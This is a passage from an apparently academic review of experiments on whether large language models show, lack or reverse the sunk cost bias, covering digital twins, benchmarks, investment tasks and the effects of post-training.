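Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) did build such pairs in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They generated 30,000 tests of 30 biases, including sunk cost, and ran them on 20 models. They found evidence of every bias in at least some models. This suggests that the null effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 does not hold for language models in general.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these tests on three models. Each model answered on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 100%, once with the feature that should trigger a bias and once without it. The trigger lowered the average answer by 4.3 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 in Llama-3.3-70B and 2.7 in Qwen2.5-72B, which looks at first like a widespread reversal. This scale is much less prone to floor effects than a yes-or-no question, because an answer can drop from 40% to 30% without reaching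 zero.

However, each of these averages pools tests of four biases: sunk cost, anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number), neglect of base rates and preference for the status quo. An average of −4 could come from a sunk cost effect of +4 and an effect of about −6.7 in each of the other three, so the sign of the average doesn't indicate the sign of the sunk cost effect. Checking for a reversal would require separate results for each bias.

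### PsyAgentBench

A model's responses to the classic vignettes are all hard to interpret because its training text includes descriptions of the experiments and their results. The model may show an effect because the situation influences it as it influences people, because it recognises the experiment and produces the expected result, or because it repeats a memorised answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, built a benchmark called PsyAgentBench to distinguish these explanations.

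The benchmark varies three features of the prompt:

- The instructions either name the experiment or present it as a routine task.
- The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. For sunk cost, the invented version replaces the familiar business scenario with made-up projects.
- The model receives no persona, a one-sentence description of a warm and cooperative character, or a one-sentence description of a sceptical and independent one.

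The 2 × 2 × 3 design has twelve combinations, or cells. For sunk cost, Bose ran 160 trials per cell at a temperature of 0.7 on gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and measured the difference in continuation rates with and without a sentence about prior investment.

| Content | Experiment named? | Cooperative persona | No persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | no | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
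| Textbook | yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.006 |
| Invented | no | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Invented | yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.019 |

For comparison, Bose puts the human effect at about 0.35. Each rate is based on 160 answers, so the three nonzero cells represent differences of one, two and three answers. All three belong to the sceptical persona, and two are negative, but differences this small can easily arise by chance.

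The sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B stayed at or near zero when the prompt was changed, although the same changes affected the model's answers in other experiments. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, where other participants all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, the model never followed them until the instructions named the experiment. It then followed them in 83.3% of trials. Naming the experiment also raised the framing effect on the textbook problem from 0.020 to 0.619, and adding the sceptical persona, a single sentence about character, reversed the effect to −0.319.

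This is strong evidence that the model did not commit the ordinary fallacy in these vignettes, since an effect of 0.35 would have been obvious. It is much weaker evidence that the model ignores sunk costs, because Bose's prompts state that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. A model that accepts this will stop in both conditions, so a reversed effect could not appear.

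Bose reports the differences between conditions but not the continuation rates behind them. The differences suggest that those rates were near zero. If the model had continued in about half of the trials, chance would have made the two conditions differ by several answers in most cells, and the probability of an exact tie would have been about 4% in each cell. Nine of the twelve cells are exact ties, which is plausible only if the model gave nearly the same answer every time it saw a given item. Since the prompts describe stopping as the better option, that answer was very probably to stop.

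The comparison with people is also indirect, because the human baseline comes from earlier research with different wording, and nobody gave Bose's prompts to human respondents. People who read that abandoning the project is more cost-effective might show a smaller effect than 0.35.

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, was among those that showed the reversed effect as digital twins in Zhang and Ma's experiment. It showed no effect in Bose's experiment, which used no survey profiles, but the profiles may not explain the difference because the two experiments also used different questions. Zhang and Ma used the coffee question, which asks for a number of cups and leaves open which choice is better, while Bose used a yes-or-no decision about a project that the prompt itself describes as a poor prospect. Isolating the profile's effect would require giving gpt-oss-120b the coffee question without a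 profile.

### More trials or more phrasings

Bose compares the result with a 2026 study by Pagliaro in the journal *Electronics*, which tested eleven biases in eight models with matched control and treatment prompts. The sunk cost effects were weak to negligible in all eight. Pagliaro also found that, for most biases, differences between phrasings of the same test added more uncertainty than random variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Many effects that were significant when the analysis counted every trial failed a stricter test of whether they held across phrasings.

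A simple formula shows why. Suppose a researcher writes k phrasings and runs n trials with each. Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of the true effect from one phrasing to another, and σ (sigma) the standard deviation that comes from random answers within a phrasing. The variance of the average effect is then

τ²/k + σ²/(kn).

Running more trials per phrasing shrinks only the second term. If τ is 10 percentage points and there are 4 phrasings, the first term alone gives a standard error of 5 points, so the total is at least 5 points whether the researcher runs 30 trials per phrasing or 3,000. An effect of 6 points in either direction would be weak evidence about sunk costs in general, even if the researcher had measured it precisely for those four phrasings.

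This also applies to PsyAgentBench, because its textbook content and its invented content each consist of one fixed scenario. "Weak to negligible" describes the size of Pagliaro's effects but not their direction, so some of the eight models may have shown small reversals.

### An investment task with room in both directions

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's two-stage investment task, which asks for an amount of money, so answers can move up or down. They ran four studies with a total of 6,500 trials. All four studies used the 16 April 2025 version of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

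The first study, with 2,000 trials, closely followed Staw's original. In the high-responsibility version, the model played the executive, saw ten years of financial data and gave the first 10 million dollars to either Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The prompt then included a warning that senior management was watching closely and that the executive's job depended on sound judgement. After seeing how its chosen division had done, the model split the other 20 million dollars between the two divisions.

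In the low-responsibility version, the model played a newly hired executive and made only the second decision. A predecessor had given the first 10 million to one division, which the researchers picked at random. The table shows how much of the 20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Model made the first choice | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
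| Predecessor made the first choice | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a division themselves gave it more money after bad results than after good ones. The model did the opposite, giving its original division 23% of the new money after bad results and 72% after good ones. Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment". The first investment was always the same amount, as in Staw's experiment, so this comparison does not measure a sunk cost effect. The model may have expected more from a division that was recovering than from one that was declining.

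After bad results, the model gave the failing division $530,000 less when the model had made the first choice than when it had inherited that choice. This is a small reversal of escalation of commitment, in which the division would have received more when the model had made the first choice. Allocations based only on future earnings would have been the same in both cases. After good results, responsibility for the first choice made no significant difference.

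The standardised effect (d = −0.54) makes the reversal look large because the model's answers clustered tightly, but the difference in money is less than 3% of the budget. The two versions also differed in more than responsibility. Only the responsible executive read a warning about its job, which might make any executive leave a failing division faster. The responsible model had also picked its division after studying the data, while the other model inherited one at random. If the data made one division look better, the two groups were deciding about different mixes of cases. A researcher could remove both problems by giving every model the same warning and matching the divisions.

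In the second study, also with 2,000 trials, the model played a consultant. A vice-president had made the first investment alone and now asked for advice on a plan for the next 20 million. The plan was either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. The table gives the share of trials in which the model supported the plan.

| Vice-president's plan | After bad results | After good results |
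|---|---|---|
| Reinvest in the same division | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Move to the other division | 12.6% | 85.8% |

As a consultant, the model never supported more money for a failing division, so in that sense it did not escalate. But it rejected most plans to move money away from the failing division and supported most plans to leave a division that was doing well. Neither pattern fits the cost-benefit reasoning that Barkett and colleagues see in these results. Their overall figure of 26% support for escalation doesn't measure escalation, because it combines support for adding money with support for moving it away. The study had no version without a first investment, so it cannot show whether past spending influenced the advice.

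### When models persist

In the third of the four studies, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about the second investment, in every run after bad results from a division they were responsible for. As peers who decided jointly, they escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%). When one was a vice-president who decided alone and the other an assistant who could only advise, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%). Barkett and colleagues conclude that discussion among equals may amplify bias in models instead of correcting it.

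Some of the study's other figures contradict this result. Consumer Products received an average share of 0.992 from the peers and 0.462 from the hierarchical pairs, which exactly match the two escalation rates. The average for all runs should then be about 0.73, but Barkett and colleagues give 0.487. They also state that about 68 runs in each group would have escalated if the structure had made no difference. Their totals imply about 182, and 68 is roughly the expected number of runs that did *not* escalate. These may be slips in the write-up, or the researchers may have coded escalation incorrectly. Until someone rechecks the data, the 99.2% is a poor basis for conclusions about groups of models.

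The fourth study, with 2,000 trials, put the model under as much pressure as possible. Its prompt described a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a competing one gained momentum. The character had stock options that depended on the declining division, and also faced a divorce, a child's college fees and the possible loss of job and reputation. The model had to split $50 million between the divisions as a leader confronting sunk costs and a legacy. It gave the declining division 68.95% of the money on average, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

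Here the model leaned the same way people do, but the study does not show that sunk costs were the reason. It had no control version, such as one with the same executive but without the twenty years of support, and compared the answers only with an even split. The stock options alone gave the character a financial reason to prop up the division, so a character who ignored the past might have made the same choice.

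The large number of trials adds less certainty than it seems to. At least half of the 2,000 answers took one of two values, since the lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%. The study is mostly a precise measurement of how one model responds to one long prompt. That prompt and the digital twins' prompt both told a model to answer as someone with a detailed life, but only the twins turned away from the earlier investment, so a detailed persona is not enough to produce a reversal.

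Much of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, but newer ones can also persist with a failing approach. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), eight of nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less likely to change strategy when given a record of ten fruitless search steps than when given a neutral record of the same length.

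## The view that training taught models the economist's rule

Economics courses teach the sunk cost fallacy as a mistake with a known correction, and AI developers train their models to avoid mistakes. One explanation of the reversed effect is therefore that post-training taught the models to decide as economics recommends, and that they keep doing so even when a prompt tells them to answer as an ordinary coffee drinker.

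### Why training is a plausible cause

When people grade a model's answers during training, an answer that honours a sunk cost is likely to get a low grade. Zhang and Ma likened their digital twins to *Homo economicus*. They suggest that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on such grades, may reward answers that are correct by the standards of logic, probability theory or economics, and suppress intuitive ones. The twins also departed from people in a test of omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in this test. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused it.

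Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, looked for such differences in new experiments. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Each person's twin, now running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The twins' profiles were fuller than before and included the person's answers to the earlier bias experiments, including the coffee question.

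One of the five distortions that Peng and colleagues describe is "hyper-rationality". Twins knew far more than their humans about fees and surcharges, chose answers that reflect stronger quantitative intuition, and were more likely to pick online content strategically in order to influence later recommendations. The studies of known psychological effects gave a less tidy picture:

| Effect | People | Twins |
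|---|---|---|
| Attraction: an option gains when a clearly worse version of it joins the list | yes | no |
| Compromise: an option gains when it becomes the middle one | no | no |
| Default, green energy: people stay with the plan they start on | yes | no |
| Default, organ donation | no | yes, strong |
| Reminders about accuracy make people more selective in sharing news | no reliable effect | yes |

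The first and third rows support the claim of hyper-rationality. Peng and colleagues also count the twins' lack of a compromise effect as support, but the people didn't show the effect either, so it reveals no difference between the two groups. In the last two rows, the twins matched the published literature better than their human counterparts did. Peng and colleagues attribute this to leakage, meaning that the model's training text included the experiment or its results. The twins therefore tended to look rational in unfamiliar experiments and to produce the textbook result in famous ones. Since the sunk cost effect is a textbook result, leakage would make the ordinary effect more likely in the coffee question, which makes the reversal harder to explain.

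The same data help explain why a trained habit might survive role-play. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from the same model's answers without a profile, and by 0.252 from the answers of the people they represented. Even a very long profile moved the model's answers only part of the way from its defaults to the human ones. Peng and colleagues think the hyper-rationality probably comes from the underlying chat model, but they leave this for others to test.

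### Human likeness before and after post-training

A base model has learned to predict text but has not gone through post-training. If post-training pulls models away from human behaviour, base models should predict people better than the assistants built from them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured the probability each model assigned to what each person did.

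In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model did better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average drop was small (d = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem step by step before they answer). But it grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved. The drop was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human heuristics and biases from text, and that reasoning training then overwrites them because it rewards correct answers.

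They also tested a rival explanation, that post-trained models simply give less varied answers. Less variety alone should not make a model's most probable answer match people less often, but the match became less frequent after post-training. However, Centaur, a Llama model that researchers had trained further on human choices, predicted people better than its base model did, even in experiments it had not seen (d = 0.28). The effect of further training therefore seems to depend on the kind of answer it rewards, as this view of the reversed effect requires.

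However, the measure's average across experiments shows that a model has moved away from people, but not whether it has stopped at the economist's answer or gone past it. If 70% of people continue with a project, a model that gives continuing a probability of 50% predicts them badly, and one that gives it 30% predicts them worse.

### Reasoning models and risky choices

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tried to find out which parts of post-training make models choose more rationally. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so a decision maker who cares only about expected payoff takes it. If the same sums are losses, they accept the certain loss of 3,500.

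Leading models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 or more with those of the ideal payoff maximiser. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. Reasoning models also gave much the same answers when the options changed places or when gains became losses, while conversational models often did not.

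These groups differ in many ways besides training, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models that come in both a conversational and a reasoning version. They fitted each model's choices with a formula from prospect theory research:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

Here u is the value the fitted model assigns to an option, and β (beta) is decisiveness. At a β of zero, every choice is a coin toss. If A's u is higher by 0.01, a model with a β of 57 chooses A 64% of the time, and a model with a β of 1,000, the highest value allowed, chooses it practically always. The table gives β for gains and then for losses.

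| Model | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values, but the direction is the same in all three pairs. They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

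The Olmo pair shows more because its developers published the intermediate versions. The reasoning version was already decisive (β of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses) after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. Later stages, which used preferences between answers and rewards for correct ones, had no systematic effect. The conversational version started from this early reasoning version, according to the paper's appendix, and its β fell to 309 and 130 after its own fine-tuning. Since both versions had reasoning training, the pair doesn't compare a model with and without it, but it does suggest that training for conversation can undo some of the rationality that reasoning training produced.

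That fits poorly with the suggestion that RLHF and instruction tuning make models follow economic norms, since those methods turn a model into a conversational assistant. There is good evidence that post-training makes models more rational, but findings differ on which part of post-training is responsible.

This explanation also doesn't fit where the reversal occurred. The original twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of a model in the less rational, conversational group. The reversal also appeared in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI built for reasoning. If mathematical training caused the reversal, it should have been absent or weaker in the conversational models. The experiment is also narrow. All its questions derive from three pairs of gambles, none involves a past investment, and it includes no base models.

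### Following the rule gives a null effect

The main objection to this view is that training towards the economist's rule should shrink the sunk cost effect to zero, not reverse it, because a perfectly rational twin would ignore the discount card. This objection applies however strong the evidence of rationality is.

The comparison with *Homo economicus* obscures this difficulty because it counts every departure from human behaviour as the same kind of result. Zhang and Ma write that the twins "missed several framing and sunk-cost effects". "Missed" is accurate for a twin that gives the same answer in both framing conditions, but a twin that turns away from the shop because it has paid for the card is making a separate error.

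### Learning the rule or learning the lesson

The view can be repaired by supposing that the models learned something simpler than the rule. Most familiar examples of sunk costs recommend stopping. The government should have cancelled Concorde, the airline should drop its outdated plane, and the ticket holder should stay out of the snowstorm. A reader could learn from these examples to compare future costs with future benefits, which is the economist's rule, or could learn only to stop. Someone who has learned only to stop treats any mention of past spending as a warning against going on.

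Both readers answer all of these examples correctly, so a grader who uses only such examples cannot tell them apart. A crude habit can produce good results in other tasks too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had five models and 120 people bet on whether a coin lay in a red or a blue box, with six to nine of the ten boxes in the likelier colour. People raised their bets as the odds improved. The top scorers, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90% at all odds. Since the likelier colour always had at least six boxes, betting high every time was enough for an excellent score. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet under 30% and scored below the human players.

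The rule and the lesson give different answers when continuing is plainly right. Suppose a firm has spent $900,000 on a custom machine that is worth nothing to anyone else in its unfinished state. A contractor will finish it for a fixed $50,000, and a customer has signed a contract to pay $200,000 on delivery. Because the price is fixed and the contract is signed, the firm's past overspending is not evidence about the future. Finishing brings in $150,000 more than it costs, so a firm following the rule would continue, even though it will lose $750,000 on the machine overall. A firm following the lesson would stop because it has already sunk $900,000 into the machine.

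Varying the amount spent provides a further test. In the formal model with a negative λ, resistance to continuing grows with the amount, whereas the lesson could take effect at any mention of a past payment. The table shows three decision makers who face the same $50,000 cost and $200,000 payment. The second has a λ of −0.2, so it continues only if the expected gain is at least a fifth of what it has spent.

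| Already spent | Follows the rule | λ = −0.2 | Has learned "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | continues | continues | continues |
| $1,000 | continues | continues | stops |
| $900,000 | continues | stops | stops |

This distinction could explain both the reversal and many of the null results. In the coffee question, neither shop is clearly better, so a learned warning about past spending could tip the decision towards Java Coffee whenever the card appears. In the usual vignettes about failing projects, a model that follows the rule and one that has learned the lesson would both stop the project, with or without a sunk cost. However, the explanation came after the results, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

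Bose's experiment cannot test this view, even with its invented scenarios, because every prompt presents abandoning the project as more cost-effective. The investment task by Barkett and colleagues is a better test because some of its divisions were recovering, but it had no version without an earlier investment. Its results are also mixed. o4-mini favoured recovering divisions when acting as an executive, which is evidence against a general habit of quitting, but it usually supported moving money out of them when acting as a consultant.

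A direct test would present the machine, or a similar project, with and without the $900,000 already spent. Almost everyone should choose to finish it even when nothing has been spent, so the item leaves hardly any room for the ordinary effect but a lot for a reversal, the opposite of the radar plane's weakness. An experimenter would want to pair it with a project that is not worth finishing, to detect a model that tends to complete projects whatever their merits.

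### What instruction tuning did to other biases

The repaired view still requires that post-training can reverse a bias, not just remove it. Some experiments provide evidence that it can, but they complicate the explanation in other ways.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases, including the certainty effect (the extra appeal of a guaranteed option) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows). Each bias was scored as the share of target answers on questions designed to trigger it, minus the share on neutral versions of those questions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) added an early Olmo model. The table combines both sets of results, and its belief bias scores are for logically valid arguments.

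| Model family | Certainty effect, base | Certainty effect, tuned | Belief bias, base | Belief bias, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Olmo | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.04 | −0.32 |

In the first three families, tuning strengthened the human bias, the opposite of what the training view predicts. But these models are old and mostly small, and training in mathematical reasoning has changed a great deal since. Part of the increase in bias may also come from tuned models understanding the question better. A base model that barely follows the question will answer both versions alike, so it will appear unbiased even if it hasn't weighed the options correctly.

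In the Olmo row, the model had no measurable effect before tuning and two significant effects in the reverse direction after it. On belief bias, tuning made the model less likely to recognise a valid argument when the conclusion was believable. This isn't an improvement in logic, so a reversed effect after tuning need not be a sign of greater rationality.

In their 2025 experiments, Itzhak and colleagues also tested whether such patterns come from the tuning data or from the base model. They tuned Olmo and T5 each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating every combination three times. The belief bias score was negative in all six Olmo runs and positive in all six T5 runs, whichever data they used. Across 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The researchers conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining,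 the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

If the reversed sunk cost effect works the same way, it would come from pretraining text about sunk costs, and tuning would only bring it out. But all the models in the swap had been tuned, so the swap shows only that the choice between two instruction datasets mattered little. Tuning itself may still matter, as Olmo's change from 0.04 to −0.32 suggests.

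The 32 biases included escalation of commitment. Its average scores for the four combinations of model and data were between 0.00 and 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to no effect, with a slight lean in the human direction. The article gives no scores for the untuned models on this bias, so it cannot show whether tuning changed the bias. *Instructed to Bias* did not include sunk cost.

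RLHF also has mixed effects. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Llama 2 models trained with RLHF reacted less than their base versions to most of the wording changes that bias human survey answers, but they generally reacted more to changes that should have no such effect. Where both versions reacted significantly, the RLHF model had the larger effect in 23 of 29 cases. Post-training can therefore make a model less responsive to what sways people and more responsive to details that don't, and a $50 card might be one such detail.

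### What the view predicts across training stages

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) points out that most researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people choose post-trained ones and implicitly assume that post-training makes no difference. Zhang and Ma call for comparing base, instruction-tuned, RLHF and reasoning models. For sunk costs, the cleanest comparison would test one model family, such as Olmo 3, on the coffee question and the two kinds of project at each published stage of its training.

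If training taught the rule, the base model should show the ordinary human effect, and later stages should shrink it to zero. If it taught the lesson, the effect should fall below zero at some stage, and the model should begin to reject even the machine that is worth finishing. Training in mathematical reasoning should then weaken the reversal, because a model that subtracts $50,000 from $200,000 can decide without a general warning about past spending. A clear reversal in the base model would count against both versions, since post-training could not have created it.

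If the base model showed no effect, the result would be ambiguous unless the experimenter had first checked that the model understood the question, for instance by cutting Java Coffee's price to $1 and seeing whether the model ordered more cups there. The existing twin results are evidence against one simple version of the view, in which each generation of post-training adds to the reversal. The DeepSeek model that didn't show the reversal was the newest of the three that Zhang and Ma tested.

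## The view that models misjudge how people decide

Suppose Maria has paid a nonrefundable $300 for ten evening classes. After three classes she finds them dull, and friends invite her to dinner on the night of the fourth. A model might choose the dinner if asked to make the decision itself, since the $300 is gone either way. The same model might predict that Maria will go to class because she hates wasting money. These answers don't conflict, because one is a decision and the other is a prediction. If Maria goes to dinner, the model was wrong about her, but its own way of handling sunk costs may still be sound.

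A digital twin succeeds when it gives the same answer as a particular person, so it has to predict that person well. The models in the coffee experiments might ignore the $50 card when making their own decision but mispredict how card holders behave. The error would then lie in their predictions about people, whereas on the training view it lies in their own decision rule. The twins' instructions are compatible with both explanations, because Toubia and colleagues told the model to answer as if it were the person in the profile. A model can do that by estimating what the person would say, or by making its own choice with the profile as background.

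The formal model can express the difference. Let λₚ be the λ that a model attributes to the person. A twin that makes a true prediction chooses to continue if

E > −λₚS.

The effect does not depend on the model's own λ. If the model predicts that people will honour sunk costs, λₚ is positive and the twins show the ordinary effect. If it predicts that people will be rational, λₚ is zero and the twins show no effect.

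### How models predict gamblers

There is good evidence that models can overestimate human rationality, though it comes from choices between gambles. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 problems from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 choices between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. In one task, the model predicted which gamble a person would choose. In another, which the paper describes as simulating a participant, the prompt simply asked the model to choose.

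Liu and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. The table shows the models' correlations when they were asked to think step by step.

| Model | With the payoff rule, predicting | With the payoff rule, choosing | With people's choices, predicting | With people's choices, choosing |
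|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude 3 Opus, which did only the prediction task, scored 0.76 with the payoff rule and 0.58 with people's choices. All five models therefore overestimated how closely people follow the payoff rule, and the more capable models generally overestimated it more.

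The models' predictions about people also hardly differed from their own choices. The models may have had a mistaken theory of how people decide, or they may have had no separate theory and answered for themselves even when asked about people. These correlations can't distinguish the two possibilities, so they support the training view about as well as this one.

A follow-up experiment suggests that GPT-4o could predict less rational choices but did not do so for people. Changing the gambler's age and sex made almost no difference to its step-by-step predictions, which correlated with the payoff rule at 0.96 to 0.97. When the prompt described the gambler as a monkey, that correlation fell to 0.87. The monkey predictions also correlated more strongly with people's actual choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the human profiles).

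The wording of the prediction prompt limits what the experiment can explain about the twins. The prompt stated that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model could reasonably take this to mean that the person follows the payoff rule, so the wording may have produced part of the excess rationality.

The excess also appeared only when the models reasoned step by step. When they answered at once, their predictions correlated with the payoff rule at 0.18 to 0.41, below the human figure. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually treated people as roughly rational but sometimes ignored the probabilities. In the coffee experiments, neither Toubia and colleagues' main version nor Zhang and Ma's asked for step-by-step reasoning, although a reasoning model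 such as gpt-oss-120b may have reasoned anyway. Most of the reversals therefore appeared under conditions closer to those in which Liu and colleagues found noisy rather than overly rational predictions.

Developers have since replaced all five of these models, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models choose more consistently with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, when they reason before answering. Without explicit task instructions, these reasoning models maximised expected gains. But these results concern the models' own choices, not their predictions of other people's. Zhang and Ma's twins provide more direct evidence because they had to answer as real people would, and they too picked the best strategy in a guessing task where most people did not. Newer models may therefore still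 overestimate human rationality, but neither experiment repeats the gambling predictions.

### What people expect of each other

Liu and colleagues suggest that people may make the same assumptions as the models about how others decide. In a second experiment, the models saw pairs of choices someone had made between bags of sweets, and judged which choice was stronger evidence that the person liked a certain sweet. For instance, someone who takes one black sweet over a bag of three others probably likes black sweets a lot. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier study. Both rankings were close to what one would infer by assuming that others choose rationally.

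But people do not make that assumption about sunk costs. In *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024) told 90 Americans about Pax, who had collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy to get and one hard to get, and could keep only one. The participants predicted which rock Pax would keep if Pax were an adult, a six-year-old, a baby, an elephant, a raccoon, a chicken or a robot. They expected the adult, the child and the robot to favour the rock that was harder to get, but not the baby or the animals. A second experiment gave similar results for adults, children and babies, but its participants did not expect robots to show the bias.

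Participants who thought that a given kind of agent could see actions as wasteful were more likely to expect that agent to keep the hard-won rock, with an average correlation of 0.46 in the first experiment and 0.48 in the second. Beliefs about regret had a similar correlation (0.44), but participants in the first experiment expected the bias in robots while denying that robots feel regret. In the second experiment, other participants predicted which rock Pax would fetch in the first place. They expected babies and chickens to avoid effort more reliably than adults would, so they did not simply think that adults care more about costs of every kind.

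People can also misjudge how others decide. Adults expect six-year-olds to be biased by sunk costs, but Howard and colleagues point out that children aged four to seven do not expect sunk costs to affect choices in very similar stories. Results also differed when each participant judged only one kind of agent, partly because of problems with the method. But earlier studies cited by Howard and colleagues support the expectation that adults honour sunk costs. If the models had simply learned how people expect each other to decide, their twins should have shown the ordinary effect.

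The human answers to the coffee question are themselves predictions, because the respondents estimated what they would do and nobody bought 20 cups of coffee. Howard and colleagues make this point about most sunk cost research, and note that the bias is less reliable in real decisions. A twin could therefore predict a person's behaviour correctly but get their survey answer wrong. This is a weak defence of the twins, because their instructions asked for the survey answer and nobody has shown that the effect would reverse in the respondents' real coffee buying.

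### Models copy the biases they read about

Language models are trained on countless descriptions of the sunk cost fallacy, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain why they fail to predict it. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins reproduced a textbook default effect even when the people they represented did not. The effect of describing a bias to a model is easier to study when the description is in the prompt, as in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), which tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B.

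Their first experiment told the model that people preferred one of two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, without describing this as a bias. The currencies had equal value, but people would, for example, choose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The model then gave its own preference between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. When the sure amount was also 10, and so worth the same as the lottery, the model took it in the popular currency but not in the other in 37.5% of runs. When the sure amount was 5, half the value of the lottery, the share fell to 17.0%.

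The models copied people's choices even when those choices were weak evidence of a preference. In another version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone might do just to get more money. The models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every run that people preferred it.

Two later experiments used loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih described a fictitious experiment on coin tosses and then offered the model the same bets. In one version, most people had turned down bets that were favourable on average, such as one that could lose $5 or win $6. In the other, most had accepted every bet up to an even one, which could lose or win $6. They estimated from the model's answers how heavily it weighed losses, with 1 meaning equal weight. Qwen's weight was 1.74 after reading about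 loss-averse people and about 0.93 after reading about people who accepted the bets. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. The size of the fictitious experiment, either 43 or 10,583 participants, made almost no difference.

Here GPT-4o followed the described behaviour more when a bet could lose $5 or win $6 than when both amounts were $6, even though refusing the first bet gives up 50 cents on average and refusing the second costs nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih think the model already had a slight aversion to losses, so it was closest to undecided about the first bet.

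In the last experiment, the model read the abstract of a real scientific review before it chose. GPT-4o's loss weight rose from 1.09 with no abstract to 1.79 with a review that put the human weight at 1.96, and was 1.04 with a review that put it at 1.07. The first review presents loss aversion as a disproportionate reaction, but the model still adopted it. The prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which comes close to an instruction to copy.

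In all these experiments, the models moved towards the behaviour described in the text, even when the text treated it as a mistake. If descriptions in training data have the same effect, text about the sunk cost fallacy should make models more likely to honour sunk costs, for themselves and probably for others. This extrapolates considerably from two older models and a different bias, but the experiments give no reason to expect a reversal.

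### What else the view must assume

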